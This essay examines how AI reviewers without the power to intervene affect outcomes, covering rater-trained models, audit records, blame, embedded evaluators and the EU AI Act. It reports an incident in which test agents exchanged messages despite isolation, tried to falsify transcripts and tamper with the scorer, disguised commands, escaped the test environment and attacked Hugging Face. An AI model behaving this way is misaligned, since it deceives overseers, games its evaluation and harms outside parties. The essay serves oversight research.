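A reviewer can also change behaviour just by seeming to be there, in the same way that drivers slow down for a speed camera if they don't know it's broken.

AI agents may respond to an imagined reviewer too. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety.

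In the test, each agent had to break into a piece of software and retrieve a code as proof. Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. Agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate found a way to exchange messages, and within hours they had worked out how to generate the codes without breaking in. But they believed the scorer would also read their transcripts and reject any code obtained in the wrong way. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI had no such check.

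The agents kept trying, looking for ways to alter their transcripts, replace the software they were supposed to attack, and tamper with the scorer. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these efforts and seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. About 700 agents took part. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues evaluated, agents had successfully disguised some of their commands, though only on a small scale.

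Expecting a reviewer therefore changed the agents' behaviour, apparently for the worse. If they had known that nobody would check, they might have submitted the codes, spoiled a benchmark result and left Hugging Face alone. One incident can't show how agents usually respond, but it shows that deterrence can fail when hiding misbehaviour looks easier than avoiding it. A reviewer who cannot intervene also can't do anything to agents that realise this.

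### Verdicts that train the next model

When a developer pays people to rate a chatbot's answers after users have read them, the raters have no power over those answers. But if the developer trains the next model on the ratings, the ratings may influence millions of later answers, even if no person looks at any individual rating. This can reduce risk, in some cases much more than blocking a single output would.

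The rater's mistakes spread in the same way. Most of the ordinary reviewer's flags are false alarms, so a developer who penalised every flagged output would mostly penalise good work. The model might still learn to avoid defects, because a defective output is much more likely to be flagged than a good one. But it could also learn any mistake the reviewer makes consistently.

Training can also strengthen the behaviour that reviewers are trying to prevent. After the Hugging Face attack, METR called for independent investigations into the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to determine, among other things, whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour. A rater who sees only single answers can't determine this, and the developer decides how to respond.

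### A record for later

A record of what a system did can help a court or regulator act later, even if the person who kept it could do nothing at the time. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack in November 2026. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he alleges OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment before the attack, while assuring the public that it watched the tests constantly. OpenAI replies that every major AI lab has identified the same problem and that the suit singles OpenAI out. Records of what the signs were and who saw them could help settle whether Bonta's allegation is true.

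A later judgment cannot undo an attack, so a record reduces risk only by leading to better behaviour in future. It could also have the opposite effect, since a company that expects a court to read its logs may keep fewer of them. The agents' attempts to falsify their transcripts show that a record needs protection from the system it describes.

### Blame without control

Records can also lead people to blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The person protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. A reviewer who can't intervene could easily be blamed this way, because the record shows that they saw the defect and the system went ahead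 anyway.

*Don't blame me* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people with no real choice feel responsible themselves. In the study, 274 people each watched videos of ten delivery-drone flights. In every flight, the drone got into trouble and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose what it should do. The screen always showed six actions, but a simulated AI system left six, four, two or one of them available, depending on the participant's group. Participants could also reject all the actions. On the last flight, every action led to a crash, so that everyone experienced at least one failure.

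People with only one available action felt less responsible than those with two, four or six. They also felt they had contributed less to the crash and known less about the situation. Having six actions instead of two made no detectable difference. The number of actions affected how responsible participants held the AI system, at least between one action and six, although the paper's abstract reports no change. It didn't affect how responsible they held the developer.

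Participants with a single action also made the best decisions, because the AI system had removed the wrong ones. Those with two actions did no better than those with six, so in this experiment restricting people improved safety only when it left them no choice between actions. Participants in all groups rejected every available action in less than 2% of decisions, presumably because doing nothing wouldn't have saved the drone.

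Faas and colleagues conclude that people feel responsible when they have a meaningful choice. But participants with several useless actions felt more responsible for the last crash than those with one, although nobody could have prevented it. They may have been thinking of earlier flights when they answered. Even so, the result suggests a designer could make reviewers feel responsible by giving them options that don't work, a risk Faas and colleagues also raise.

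The participants were volunteers with nothing at stake, and the experiment measured how they judged themselves. It doesn't show whether an employer or a court would blame them, which is the kind of blame Elish's term describes. A company can reduce the risk of such blame by recording what each reviewer could stop, so that nobody later assumes a reviewer who could only read outputs had the power to block them.

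### False assurance

Green warns that human oversight can make a faulty algorithm look acceptable, and the warning also applies to review without the power to intervene. In the stop-or-continue example, keeping a system with a 20% defect rate running loses 120,000. If a review that nobody reads made that mistake one percentage point more likely, the expected loss would rise by 1,200, far more than the reviews cost.

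Companies want outside review to increase confidence. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists fostering trust as one aim of outside testing, alongside checking safety claims and protecting against blind spots. This is fine if people come to trust the system only as much as the tests justify. But outside testers often depend on what the company shows them, which can make a system look better than it is.

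An experiment by Yorke (2026), in *Beyond accuracy*, shows that a reported figure can easily improve without any answer changing. Yorke had the language model GPT-4o sort 1,200 questions to UK prime ministers into 21 policy topics, using eight set-ups. The main set-up agreed with human coders on 69.6% of the questions. Leaving out the questions on which the set-ups disagreed raised this to 79.0%. A reviewer who saw only the higher figure, and had no right to ask for the full results, would give the public a false impression without making a mistake.

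### What METR's investigation changed

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI's offices for six days between 29 July and 16 August 2026, more than two weeks after the attack began, and nothing they found could have stopped it. Their investigation excluded OpenAI's plans for preventing a repeat. They had about 1,300 transcripts, too many to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

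OpenAI could redact any non-public information from Wijk and colleagues' report, except the general scope and terms of the work. For example, it allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version. Wijk and colleagues say that, apart from the redactions they describe, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

The investigation had some well-documented effects on what people knew, but these did not change what the agents could do. OpenAI had originally invited the team for two days. It asked them back after their first report raised questions about how OpenAI had assembled the data. After their second report noted gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them again and provided a fuller set of transcripts. OpenAI's own report on the attack also drew partly on their work.

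It is harder to say what else the investigation led to. OpenAI says it has responded to the attack with stronger controls on its agents and more isolated test environments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In September, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies, and in November California sued OpenAI. METR's report could have prompted all of this, but OpenAI had already disclosed the attack in July. CBS News traces the lawsuit to the attack, and CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) connects Anthropic's promise with researchers who had left the company and voiced fears about the technology.

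Better evidence of the report's influence would be a document showing that a decision-maker relied on it, or a comparison with a similar incident at another company that no outsider investigated.

A reviewer who can't demand access also has to consider whether they will be invited back. Wijk and colleagues say that METR depends on good relations with AI companies. They knew that a critical report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders again, and this affected some of their editing decisions. They stand by their conclusions, but an investigator with a legal right to the evidence wouldn't have faced the same pressure.

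### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee-like access". The companies negotiated separately with evaluators, and by late November their agreements had quite different terms.

| Company and evaluator | Subject | Main limits |
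|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: METR | Risks, incidents and company practices | No customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture |
| Anthropic: SecureBio | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of a risk report | Needs approval to publish |
| OpenAI: METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One training run |
| OpenAI: Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers | Four months; OpenAI selects which staff to approve |
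| OpenAI: Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for misbehaviour | Six weeks; no public results on internal-only models |
| OpenAI: Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

METR has the strongest position at Anthropic. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto their findings, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted content. Earlier that week, Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, so the negotiations seem to have mattered.

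Critics say the terms of OpenAI's program don't match its promise. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, points out that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx thinks such conversations are important because employees can tell evaluators what they are missing.

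OpenAI replies that there are no standards yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that an investigation isn't truly independent if the company has the final say over much of what investigators examine.

Employees may also hesitate to talk because they fear for their jobs. In October, OpenAI fired three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whoever is right, people with that fear are less likely to tell an evaluator where to look.

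Some of the terms do protect readers from false assurance. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's conditions. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI also can't ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

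A reviewer can have influence over a lab without being independent of it. Goodfire's findings go mainly to OpenAI researchers, who can use them to fix a training run, and thezvi thinks this looks a lot like contract work. Goodfire may therefore do more than the other reviewers to prevent harm directly while giving the public the least reason to trust its verdict. Money raises a similar problem at Anthropic, which will pay the consultancy Accenture directly for embedded work. As Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes, Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group, and a group of evaluators has argued that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess.

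These terms mostly concern what evaluators can see and publish. None of the rights in these accounts would let an evaluator stop a training run or delay a release. Evaluators can influence the decision to release a model, but the company makes it. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov, who works on standards at the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, describes a cycle in which companies test a model, fix it and test it again before they decide whether to release it.

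### A reviewer that can compel

The European Commission, by contrast, has had the power since August 2026 to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts. Where necessary, it can require the provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that breaks the rules or refuses access can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

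The Commission still needs observers, because it can act well only if it learns about a problem in time. The Act therefore lets a panel of independent scientists formally alert the Commission to a model that seems to pose a specific risk. The scientists can't restrict a model themselves, but their warning goes to a body that can. METR's findings, by contrast, go first to the company and then to the public, which has no direct control over the company.

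### Do audits lead to change?

A few studies have examined what happens after outsiders audit an AI system. In 2018, an audit called *Gender Shades* found that face-analysis products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ misclassified the gender of darker-skinned women much more often than that of lighter-skinned men. The auditors had no power over these companies. One of the follow-up studies, *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019), retested the products and found that their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 18 to 30 percentage points. Products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit hadn't covered, had error rates of 31% and 23% for the same group.

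The difference suggests that publicly naming a company can push it to act, but doesn't prove it. The auditors didn't choose the named companies at random, and some might have improved anyway. These companies also knew which test they had failed, so they may have improved more on that test than in ordinary use.

Other audits have had less effect. In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) looked at audits by regulators, journalists, academics, consultancies and others, and found that only some led to the accountability the auditors wanted. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) compared AI audits with those in finance, health and environmental regulation. They concluded that audits alone are unlikely to hold companies to account and that much depends on the institutions around them.

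Evaluators could make their influence easier to judge by recording, for each finding, what the company already planned to do, what it did after hearing the result, and whether anyone outside the company tested the fix.
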